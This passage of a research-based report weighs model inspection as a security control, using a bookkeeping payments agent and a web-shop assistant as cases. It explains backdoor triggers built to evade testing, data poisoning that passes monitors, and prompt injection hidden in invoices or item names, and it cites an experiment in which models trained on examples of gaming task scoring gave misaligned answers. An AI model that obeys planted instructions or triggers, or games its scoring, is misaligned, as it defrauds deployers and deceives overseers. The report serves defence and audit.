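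Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of each chunk, detected 72.7% of the harmful ones at the 5% setting. It is a general-purpose model given a prompt about cyber misuse, whereas the researchers had trained the probe for this one task. Language models raised fewer false alarms than the probe on the coding sessions, so the probe's advantage was in locating harm within long records of agents' work. The probe's accuracy fell as sessions grew longer but stayed higher than that of the alternatives. The estimate for the longest sessions is imprecise because only 29 had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk in question.

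For an agent that sends money, an alarm also has to arrive in time. In 66% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk. It came later in 28% and never came in 6%. A late alarm could still help an investigator, but the agent might already have sent the money.

Reading activations during live use slows a model slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared its processors and 0.6% less when the probe had a processor to itself.

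OpenAI also uses activation probes to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which the probes are "Layer 0", followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and people.

### How many alarms are real

When malicious requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its probe flags 90% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the rest. The probe raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

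In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Cutting the false-alarm rate f to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms and raises the share of alerts that are real attacks to about 47%. Increasing the detection rate r from 90% to 100% at the original f would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. When attacks are this rare, most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms.

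The formula also shows why a score of 0.82 doesn't mean an 82% chance of an attack. A probe learns its scores from the mix of conversations it trains on, and about 46% of those in the Beam probe's training set contained something harmful, thousands of times the share in this example.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews all 1,090 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about 62% are real, but nine more attacks are missed. The language model, which takes more compute than the probe, has read only about a thousandth of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the probe's mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the scores from a probe and a separate language model agreed less closely than the scores from two language models, which is a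 good reason to combine a probe with a language model.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for the bookkeeping firm than for a service with a million requests. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 invoices a month, two of which carry hidden instructions, and its probe catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate invoices. It would get about 12 alarms a month, of which about 15% would be real. That low percentage would be acceptable because an employee can telephone 12 suppliers in a morning. The same probe would produce about 5,000 false alarms on a million requests.

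### Judged like any other detector

An auditor can audit a probe without understanding why it works. The auditor sends it known attacks and known harmless inputs, counts the errors, and checks that an alarm stops the payment. An auditor would test a spam filter the same way.

If the probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless invoices, its true false-alarm rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for planted habits. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 invoices, again with no false alarms. The firm may have that many old invoices, but it will have to create most of the test attacks itself, and someone other than the probe's developer should write them. If all the planted instructions in the training set came from one template, the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

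Error rates cover only the inputs someone thought to test. Understanding the probe would be valuable because it might let a person predict where it would fail. But text classifiers have the same weakness, and companies rely on them as controls without understanding them in this way. In both cases, the sensible response is to test new kinds of attack regularly and keep other defences behind the detector.

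Interpretability here means understanding a model's computation, and a probe reads the model's internals without giving anyone that understanding. If a standard requires a company to detect misuse, the company may be able to comply with either a probe or a text classifier that never uses the activations, so the standard requires detection, not interpretability. The company should record its probe under input filtering or monitoring, with the threshold, the error rates and the action that follows an alarm. Listing it under "explainability" would be wrong, because a score of 0.97 doesn't give a customer a usable reason for a decision.

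### Who can run one

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so only the model provider or a deployer that holds the weights can do it. For such deployers, *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. The library can stop a request, flag it or only record the score. The deployer also chooses what happens if the probe doesn't return a score in time. The bookkeeping firm should choose to stop the request, since a delayed invoice does far less harm than an unchecked payment.

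The library doesn't include trained probes, so the firm would have to supply its own. It would also have to connect the alarm to the payment software. On vLLM, the model writes at least one more token after an alarm before it stops, so the payment software should wait for the probe's result before it sends money. Fine-tuning the agent again will change its activations, so the firm should repeat the error tests each time and probably retrain the probe.

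The probe would also cover only the threat it was trained on. Anthropic's system detects help with weapons and Beam's detects cyber misuse, but neither was built to find a hidden payment instruction. *AASE* (2026) proposes probes for prompt injection against agents, and Anthropic has had good results with probes for planted triggers. The firm would still have to test any such probe on its own agent.

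The shop can't run a probe on its hosted assistant. It could pass the same conversations through an open-weight model and probe that, but it would be paying for a second model, and the activations would not be the assistant's. A text classifier would usually be simpler.

The shop can ask its provider for evidence about which kinds of misuse the provider monitors, the error rates for the version the shop uses, how those rates change in long conversations, and whether anyone tells the shop about an alarm. Even with good answers, the shop would learn little about its main threat, which is a customer asking for somebody else's order. That customer isn't seeking help with a weapon, and the lookup software already refuses the request whatever the model writes.

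## Backdoors and the limits of testing

Backdoors are the best argument for requiring interpretability. A detector's error rates cover only the kinds of attack somebody has tried on it, and an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that nobody is likely to try. A backdoored model can therefore behave properly on every input a tester chooses. But the rule that links the trigger to the bad behaviour must be somewhere in the weights, so someone who could read the weights might find it without guessing the trigger. If this worked reliably, inspection could give an auditor evidence that no practical amount of testing would provide.

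### How a backdoor gets in

Model providers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that the content at an address may change after someone adds it to the list. A company that fine-tunes a model adds its own examples, which an employee or contractor could alter. The supplier of a finished model can also edit its weights without poisoning any data.

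Someone could use any of these routes to plant a backdoor in the bookkeeping firm's payments agent. Suppose the backdoor makes the agent treat an invoice's bank details as verified if the invoice carries a certain reference code. The agent handles every other invoice as well as before. The firm tests it on a thousand old invoices, none of which contains the code, and finds nothing wrong.

OWASP acknowledges this problem in its entry on continuous validation, which means repeatedly testing a model against a fixed set of examples. It recommends this for catching sudden changes in behaviour, including those caused by cruder kinds of poisoning. But it calls continuous validation "typically not suitable" for backdoors, because test sets would not normally contain the trigger and attackers often design backdoors to pass such tests.

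### What ten thousand clean tests can prove

Suppose the firm draws 10,000 test invoices at random from the kind it normally receives, and the agent handles them all correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

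For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A firm with 2,000 invoices a month could then expect at most about one mishandled invoice every seven weeks. The limit is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it holds only for invoices like those tested.

Now suppose the trigger is a phrase that turns up by chance in one input out of 10¹². The expected number of times it appears in the test is

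10,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁸

so the firm has about one chance in 100 million of seeing the backdoor even once. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 3 × 10¹² tests, which would take 95 years at a thousand tests a second. The attacker knows the phrase and needs one invoice. The agent's failure rate could be below 0.03% on ordinary invoices and close to 100% on the attacker's.

An attacker can easily design a backdoor trigger that appears in only one in 10¹² inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a kind that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. If each phrase independently appears in one in a million inputs, both appear together in one in 10¹². A tester who happens to use only one of the phrases sees nothing unusual.

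A backdoor's trigger can also be a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The firm could test a downloaded model for years without activating a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning, then activate it by training the model on its own invoices. It should therefore repeat its tests after fine-tuning.

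### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their percentage. Large models are therefore easier to poison than they would be if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the large amount of text they train on. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work.

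Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Phrases similar to the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor, so a tester who tried one would have learned little. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

The experiments undermine the idea that a provider's dataset is too big for one person to poison. They don't establish that 250 documents could plant a subtle rule about payments in a far larger model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026 standards, and the backdoor produced gibberish, which any user would notice.

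#### Clean data can make it worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, but did not answer anyone else in German.

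In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so a model in training could link German to either one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training favours the link to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task. Adding general instruction data instead of the clean examples did not have this effect.

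The researchers found a smaller effect with more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the scoring of simple tasks, always under one unusual system prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on only these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. When they mixed in clean examples, the figure rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed near 4% under an ordinary one.

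An auditor therefore can't clear a contractor's batch of training examples by fine-tuning a copy of the model on that batch alone. The batch may have no effect until it is combined with the rest of the data, so the firm has to test the model it trained on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues used only two small language models and data they built themselves, and mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights. These conditions don't closely match how a large provider trains a model, but they are fairly close to what a small bookkeeping firm would do.

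#### Data that passes a screen

The obvious alternative is to read the training data, which most companies would have to automate. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such an automated screen at Anthropic. They asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Few real attackers could practise against the defender's own monitor, and the monitor is only one of several defences.

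A screen can fail without any such rehearsal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran two automatic screens over sets of training text that taught models false facts. One way of presenting the falsehoods made the model misaligned and another didn't, but neither screen flagged more than 2.25% of any set. The same screens flagged between 76% and 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice, so they weren't simply weak.

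Poisoned examples at the bookkeeping firm would look even more innocent. Each would be an ordinary invoice with an ordinary approval, so a screen for harmful content would not flag it. A search for unfamiliar accounts is more likely to find them.

A firm with the weights can also measure how a training example would change the model. During training, each example pushes the weights in some direction, and this push (the gradient) can be similar for two examples that look nothing alike. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to compare these pushes across a whole dataset and reports processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. The first test used insecure programming examples that make a model harmful in unrelated ways. This is a promising use of white-box access because it points to examples that a person can then read and remove. Clarke and colleagues'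 result is a reason for caution, since an example's effect may depend on data that a one-at-a-time comparison leaves out.

### Looking for the backdoor in a finished model

The firm will never see the provider's original training data, so for an early backdoor it can only examine the model. The first encouraging result came in 2024, when Anthropic trained linear probes on models its researchers had backdoored. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The firm would need to know the number of false alarms at a particular threshold, which AUROC doesn't give.

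Some of those probes worked even though the researchers trained them on general pairs of contrasting texts that contained no hint of the trigger. Such a probe reacts when the trigger arrives and the model starts to change its behavior, so it can't find a dormant backdoor. This suits a running payments agent because an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor, so the firm doesn't have to guess it. But the researchers used their own models, and a backdoor in another family of models, or one that an attacker trained to evade a known probe, may not leave the same signal.

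#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger itself in open-weight models. A model tends to memorise parts of the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets it to generate text and collects what looks memorised. It picks out recurring strings, tests how each one affects the model's attention and range of outputs, and produces a ranked list of suspected triggers. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, and it only runs the model, without retraining it. The Biggish reports that it works on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Many companies run much larger open-weight models.

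Anyone can check the list, which isn't true of most interpretability findings. The firm can paste each suspected phrase into copies of ordinary invoices and see whether the agent behaves differently. A false alarm would waste a few minutes of testing but wouldn't force the firm to reject a good model.

Microsoft says the scanner keeps false positives low (The Hacker News, 2026). A buyer should ask how many clean models that claim is based on. If a scanner flagged none of 20 clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the invoices.

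The scanner is best suited to fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output differs each time. The paper also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

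*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later reported a test that supports that warning. The test used a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, as in the scanner's first step, only one related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only the sampling step, and the paper was proposing its own method, but the weakness is plausible because a manner of speaking leaves no fixed phrase to memorise. The paper's own score ranked the one relevant sample second out of 512, between two meaningless fragments of arithmetic.

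#### Other ways to search

Testers can also search for triggers systematically instead of trying phrases at random. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) uses optimisation to find the phrase that makes the model's output most malicious. The paper reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so the search can try every candidate in one place. A prompt that is merely similar to the trigger sometimes activates the backdoor too, though less often. When Clarke and colleagues used a system prompt that only resembled their trigger, 9.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 15.7% for the exact prompt and 5.0% for the untrained model. My invented odds of one in 10¹² would be too pessimistic for a backdoor that responds to similar prompts.

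This kind of search still needs a sign of malice that software can score. Software can easily score insults and gibberish, but a request to pay a fraudster looks the same as a legitimate payment request.

After an incident, the firm is in a better position because it probably has an invoice that contains the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) started from known triggers in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to separate triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, but switching off certain others suppressed it. These backdoors only made a model change language. The paper is better evidence that inspection can explain a known backdoor than that it can find a new one.

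### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A bank might pay another company to train a model for approving loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the company could keep a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper gives two constructions, which differ in what the bank can examine.

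One construction can add a backdoor to any model, and a bank that can only send applications and read decisions can't detect it. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a hidden signature check to the model. If details in an application form a valid signature, the model gives the decision the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that reveals the difference. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time, as people also do when they rely on signed software updates.

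This result is the strongest formal argument for inspecting a model's internals. It shows that some backdoors will survive any feasible amount of black-box testing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay hidden from a bank that looks inside the model.

The other construction works even against a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company follows the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. These include finding short distances in grids with very many dimensions and finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

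That proof covers two simple kinds of classifier, both of which use many randomly chosen features. The language model behind the payments agent has many layers of trained weights and isn't covered, so the proof doesn't show that a backdoor in the agent would be undetectable. It does rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. An auditor can't support a certification that a language model "contains no backdoors", because no known method can establish that.

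The attacker in the theorem also controls the training. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected that the resulting backdoors would probably be detectable in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related result for backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule by training on those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't have learned it either. Tests on four models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

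But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and the bookkeeping firm has none until someone attacks it. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a secret key directly into the weights, as the supplier of a downloaded model could. The firm is therefore more likely to detect an insider's poisoned invoices than a skilled supplier's tampering. It can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove the tampering, because the signature backdoors can survive further training.

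### Provenance, permissions and inspection

A deployer can also reduce the risk without looking for a backdoor, by tracking provenance, the record of where a model and its data came from and who changed them. For a downloaded model, OWASP recommends checking a cryptographic signature that covers every file the model needs to run, including the tokenizer and configuration. For a model the deployer fine-tunes, it recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights and comparing it before each deployment. It also recommends having different people write, review and deploy changes to an agent's behaviour, which would make it harder for a dishonest employee to tamper with the agent.

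| Measure | Helps against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Someone altering the file after release | A backdoor that was there at release |
| A trusted supplier | A supplier that plants a backdoor on purpose | Poisoned web text that the supplier never noticed |
| Checksums and change records for training data | Someone editing examples after review | Bad examples that the reviewer approved |
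| Trigger scanner | Fixed phrases that the model has memorised | Triggers based on topic or context |
| Probe on the running model | Misbehaviour similar to what it was trained to detect | A backdoor built to evade it |
| Limits on what the agent can do | Harm above the limit, whatever the cause | Harm below the limit |

An auditor can verify a model's provenance exactly, and with little effort, by comparing checksums. But if the supplier released a poisoned model, a valid signature proves only that the firm received that model unaltered.

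Limits on what the agent can do are effective however the backdoor got in, even if it is undetectable. The firm's existing limit applies to each payment separately, so an attacker with a working trigger could send 50 invoices for €9,900 each and collect €495,000 without any approval. OWASP recommends cumulative limits for this reason. The firm should cap the daily total that the agent can send to new accounts, and hold the first payment to any new account until an employee has phoned the supplier. An auditor can test both rules in an afternoon without knowing anything about the model.

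Inspecting the model would still help the firm with those rules in place, because it has the weights, it fine-tunes on data an insider could access, and strangers can send its agent any text. A scan of the downloaded model, repeated after fine-tuning, would cost little if the scanner supports a model of that size. A probe could catch an attack that stayed under the payment limits. Neither is a good reason to delay the hold on new accounts, which protects more money and is much easier to verify.

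The shop can't inspect its hosted model and would gain little from doing so, because a trigger wouldn't get anyone past the lookup software. The shop can ask its provider how it protects its training data and whether it scans for backdoors.

Inspection matters most to deployers that can't put a simple limit on the harm. Suppose a software company uses a downloaded open-weight model to write code for its customers. A backdoor could add one vulnerable line among thousands of good ones, and no rule like a payment cap would stop it. The company has a strong reason to scan the model, but Microsoft's scanner failed to find every trigger when the backdoor produced insecure code. The company should still run the scan, and have a person review the code.

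## How to decide and record that the control does not apply

The shop with the support assistant would gain little from inspecting its hosted model, but it still has to fill in the control's entry on its checklist. "Not applicable" is a claim about the system that an auditor can test. A deployer that writes it because the work looks difficult, or because a supplier does it, has made the wrong claim, even if its system is safe.

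### How a control becomes applicable

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), or ISO/IEC 27001, requires a company to assess its risks, decide how to treat each one and work out which controls it needs. The company then compares those controls with the list in the standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. In a Statement of Applicability, it records the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether it has implemented them, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A controls. The company can't use the statement to exclude the standard's main clauses, such as the duty to assess risks.

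A control can be applicable but not yet implemented. The *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), published by the software company Visma Verzuim, has separate columns for whether a control applies, the justification and the control's status. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk, so someone is accountable for each gap.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, uses the same kind of statement. Its text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), gives two grounds for excluding a control: the risk assessment doesn't find it necessary, and outside requirements either don't demand it or do allow an exception. A company should check both, because the law can require an explanation that reduces no security risk. An exclusion can also apply to just one AI system, so the shop could exclude a control for its support assistant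 and still apply it to a system that decides on credit. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) notes that certification auditors check whether a company had good grounds for each omission.

US federal agencies and other organisations can start from a ready-made set of controls, called a baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53B* (2020) describes how to tailor a baseline to a particular system. The organisation must account for every control, record why it removed any of them and get a responsible official to approve the reasons. Removing a control on wireless networks, for instance, is easy to justify if the organisation neither uses wireless nor has to. But NIST considers it inappropriate to remove a control that serves a federal legal or policy requirement, unless the requirement doesn't cover the system.

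Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reports that users of the AI Controls Matrix are also meant to choose, from its 247 control objectives, the ones that apply to their role and systems.

### Five entries that deployers confuse

| Entry | What the deployer claims | What an auditor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The system has no threat, duty or object for the control to act on | The threat list, the legal check and the system's permissions |
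| Supplier's responsibility | Another organisation operates the control | Recent evidence that it does, for the version in use |
| Met by a compensating control | The risk is real, and a different measure reduces it about as well | A test of the other measure |
| Applicable, not implemented, risk accepted | The risk is real and remains | Who accepted it, why, and until when |
| Implemented at a low degree | The system needs only a little of the control, and has it | The degree in writing, and a check that the system meets it |

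NIST calls a control that another organisation operates a common control, which a system can inherit. The deployer doesn't have to build it again, but NIST expects the deployer to judge whether the inherited control gives enough protection, and the supplier to make its assessment results available. If the provider has told the shop nothing about how it inspects its models, the shop has no basis to claim it has inherited an inspection. The shop and the provider can also share a control. For example, the provider might monitor for misuse across all its customers while the shop limits what its own assistant can look up.

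A compensating control is for a company that still needs the protection but can't reasonably use the listed control because it is technically infeasible, too expensive or harmful to the business. For example, a small company that can't split a sensitive job between two people might audit that job more often. NIST asks the company to explain how the substitute meets the requirement and why it couldn't implement the original, and to accept any remaining risk. NIST also warns against using a substitute to avoid a requirement. A payment cap can therefore replace inspecting a model when the concern is fraud, but it can't replace giving people the reasons that the law requires the company to provide.

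Recording a risk as accepted is respectable, though deployers tend to avoid it because the entry puts somebody's name beside a known gap. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to assess the risk of each policy exception and log any compensating controls with it. It also describes how the company StackAware sorted the risks of using OpenAI's models. StackAware accepted one risk as marginal, reduced another by opting out of having its data used for training, and passed on some of its litigation risk through OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims. All three risks stayed on the record. A promise of compensation can pay for a loss, but it doesn't remove the threat, so it doesn't justify writing "not applicable" either.

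For GRC-13 and GRC-14, a low degree of implementation is often more accurate than "not applicable", because even a service that needs very little explainability needs some. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests basing the degree on how critical the use is, who the audience is and what regulation applies. An assistant that tells people their delivery dates needs little explainability by all three criteria, but it still needs some because it has an audience.

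If a form has one line for "explainability/interpretability", the deployer should split that line in two, one for the reasons the deployer gives people and one for inspecting the model's internals as a security measure.

### Four questions

None of these standards provides a test specific to explainability or interpretability. The questions below combine the standards' rules with the evidence on what the methods can do. They are original to this report, and no standards body has adopted them.

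1. Does a law, a contract or an adopted standard name the control?
2. Does any threat on the deployer's list depend on knowing why the model acted or what it contains?
3. Can this deployer run a method with a known error rate on that threat?
4. Would other controls contain the harm if the model behaved arbitrarily?

If a law, contract or adopted standard names the control, the control applies to whatever degree the text requires. An optional document, such as NIST's overlays for AI systems, counts only if the deployer has committed to it. If nothing names the control, the deployer has no duty to apply it, but still has to consider the threats before deciding that the control does not apply.

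To answer the question about threats, the deployer asks of each one whether someone who understood the model could prevent, detect or limit harm that would otherwise get through. This step rules out many threats. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* gives the example of an agent that could be open to prompt injection because it reads untrusted text. If the company's only worry is a leak of sensitive data, and the system cannot send data to an attacker, OWASP considers the threat theoretical and sees no need to treat it. A deployer can write "not applicable" if no duty or threat requires it to understand the model.

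If such a threat exists, the deployer needs a method it can run and whose errors it has measured. A probe that the bookkeeping firm has tested on its own agent qualifies. A scanner that somebody else tested on smaller models may still be worth running, but it doesn't meet this requirement. If no method qualifies, the threat remains, and the deployer must rely on a supplier, use a compensating control or accept the risk.

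The last question assumes that the model will write the worst text and request the worst action that the surrounding software permits. This is pessimistic, but it avoids arguments about how likely a backdoor is. An auditor can easily test this case by replacing the model with a short script that sends the most harmful requests it can, then checking which ones the software carries out. If the software stops them, it is the deployer's compensating control. Otherwise, the deployer should change the system or get someone with enough seniority to accept the loss.

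### The support assistant

If the shop's policy adopts the AI Controls Matrix, the shop has to address GRC-13 and GRC-14. It must also tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internals to anyone. Whether inspecting those internals would improve the shop's security depends on how well four ordinary measures work without inspection.

The most important is least privilege, which means giving a model only the access its task needs. OWASP recommends that an AI system act with the permissions of the person it serves. The shop's lookup software should therefore take the customer's identity from the sign-in, never from the model's output. An auditor can test this by signing in as one customer and sending the software a request for another customer's order. If the software refuses, nobody needs to explain what might cause the model to make such a request.

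The shop also has to check the assistant's output, because text alone can leak data even if the assistant can't send email. OWASP describes an attack in which a manipulated model writes a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data in the URL. The reader's browser sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the image. Suppose the shop also sells goods for outside sellers, who write their own item names. A seller could hide an instruction in an item name, and the assistant would read it when a buyer asked about the order. The buyer's chat window could then send the buyer's address to the seller's server, or show a link to a fake page demanding €2 to release the parcel.

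The shop can stop both attacks by displaying the assistant's replies as plain text and allowing links only to its own site. It can also have software compare any delivery date in a reply with the date in the order record. RAND, a research organisation, includes this kind of check in its list of controls for AI in external products, where it recommends validating a model's output with deterministic code. (Deterministic code always gives the same result for the same input, unlike a second language model.)

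When the other measures fail, logs let the shop work out which customers saw a bad reply, though they don't prevent anything themselves. The shop should log every lookup request, including those its software refused, along with the record returned and the reply. OWASP treats a high rate of refused requests from one agent as a sign that the agent is compromised or misconfigured. The RAND list includes logs that reveal tampering.

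Finally, the shop needs people to attack the assistant. If they make 300 attempts to get a fraudulent link into a reply and none succeeds, the true success rate for attempts like theirs is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. OWASP suggests looking first for tests that the supplier or others have run, and commissioning new ones if there are none. The shop also has to decide what counts as harm. It may not be worth spending much money to prevent a rude remark that a customer took ten minutes to coax out of the assistant.

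These measures leave some gaps. The assistant might tell a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30, and no filter will catch every plausible false statement. Only the lookup software protects other people's orders, so a bug there would be serious. The provider also receives every conversation in readable form, because the model needs readable text as input. Inspecting the model's activations wouldn't close any of these gaps for the shop. If the provider learned why its model gives false return periods, it might train a better model, but the shop would still have to correct the reply and decide whether to honour the longer return period.

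The shop's two entries could read as follows. The names of the posts, the dates and the test results are invented.

| | Explainability (GRC-13 and GRC-14) | Inspecting the model's internals as a security control |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Implemented at a low degree | Not applicable |
| Reason | Customers need to know that they are talking to an AI and that delivery details come from order records. A wrong date does little harm. Nobody at the shop can establish why the model chose its words. | No law, contract or adopted standard requires it. The assistant can only read the signed-in customer's orders and write plain text. No threat on the list of 1 December 2026 depends on knowing the model's internals. |
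| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of IT security |
| Evidence | Notice in the chat window; written degree of explainability; evaluation record | Permission settings; refused requests for other customers' orders; output filter tests; 300 attack attempts without success; sample of logs |
| Next review | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Reopen if | The assistant starts to make or influence decisions about people, or regulation changes | The assistant gains a new permission or data source, the shop fine-tunes a model, the provider changes the model, or a new threat or inspection tool appears |

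In this system, a backdoor in the hosted model could only produce a bad lookup request or a bad reply, and the shop already assumes that the model may produce either at any time. The shop can give this answer if an auditor objects that a backdoor is a threat that depends on what the model contains, which is true of backdoors in general. The provider's protection of its model belongs on the shop's line for supplier management, where the shop should ask for evidence.

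### The payments agent

The answer to the question about threats rules out "not applicable" for the payments agent. If the firm faces hidden instructions, altered fine-tuning data or a backdoor in the downloaded model, someone who knew what had influenced the agent or what its weights contained could prevent a loss. The firm also holds the weights, so it can inspect them. Inspection might not be worth the money, but the control would still apply.

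The firm can measure a probe's error rate on hidden instructions, but it has no error rate for a backdoor scanner on its own model. An accurate entry therefore has to cover the threats separately.

The firm can test whether other controls would contain the harm by replacing the agent with a script that requests the worst payments possible. If the firm has adopted the hold on new accounts, the script can't send money straight to a stranger, but it can still pay a known supplier five times for one invoice. Ordinary software can block that by matching each payment to an unpaid invoice and a purchase order. If the firm lets the agent pay invoices for work that has no purchase order, an inflated one from a dishonest supplier may still get through. OWASP acknowledges that permission checks don't catch a request that is valid in form but wrong in context.

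A limit on the daily total lets you calculate the remaining risk. If the agent can send at most €50,000 a day without approval, and somebody reviews the payments once a week, a manipulated agent could lose €250,000 over five working days. Reviewing the payments every evening would reduce that to €50,000 for perhaps half an hour's work.

Payments above €10,000 need a different safeguard, because the agent could show an employee one payment and submit another. OWASP recommends tying each approval to the exact details of the action, so that the software rejects the payment if the amount or account has changed since the employee approved it.

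The firm's explainability line is the easier of the two because a payment record that names the invoice and any change in bank details would satisfy it. The firm's entry for inspection could look like this, again with invented details.

| | Inspecting the model's internals as a security control |
|---|---|
| Entry | Applicable. Implemented for hidden instructions. Not implemented for backdoors and poisoned fine-tuning data, which have compensating controls. Remaining risk accepted. |
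| Method in use | A probe reads every invoice, and an alarm holds the payment. In tests it caught 180 of 200 planted instructions and flagged 15 of 3,000 ordinary invoices. |
| Compensating controls | Hold on new accounts; matching of payments to invoices and orders; daily limit of €50,000; review every evening; checks on changes to the fine-tuning data |
| Why not implemented for backdoors | The firm will run a trigger scan but has no detection rate for its own model, so it doesn't rely on a clean result. |
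| Remaining risk | Up to €50,000 in a day, paid to accounts the firm already knows. The managing director accepts this until 1 June 2027. |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Evidence | Probe test set and results; results of the script test; records of alarms and holds; approval records; checksums of the model and the data |
| Reopen if | The firm fine-tunes or replaces the model, raises a limit, gives the agent a new tool or lets it assess suppliers, or if a scanner with a measured detection rate becomes available |

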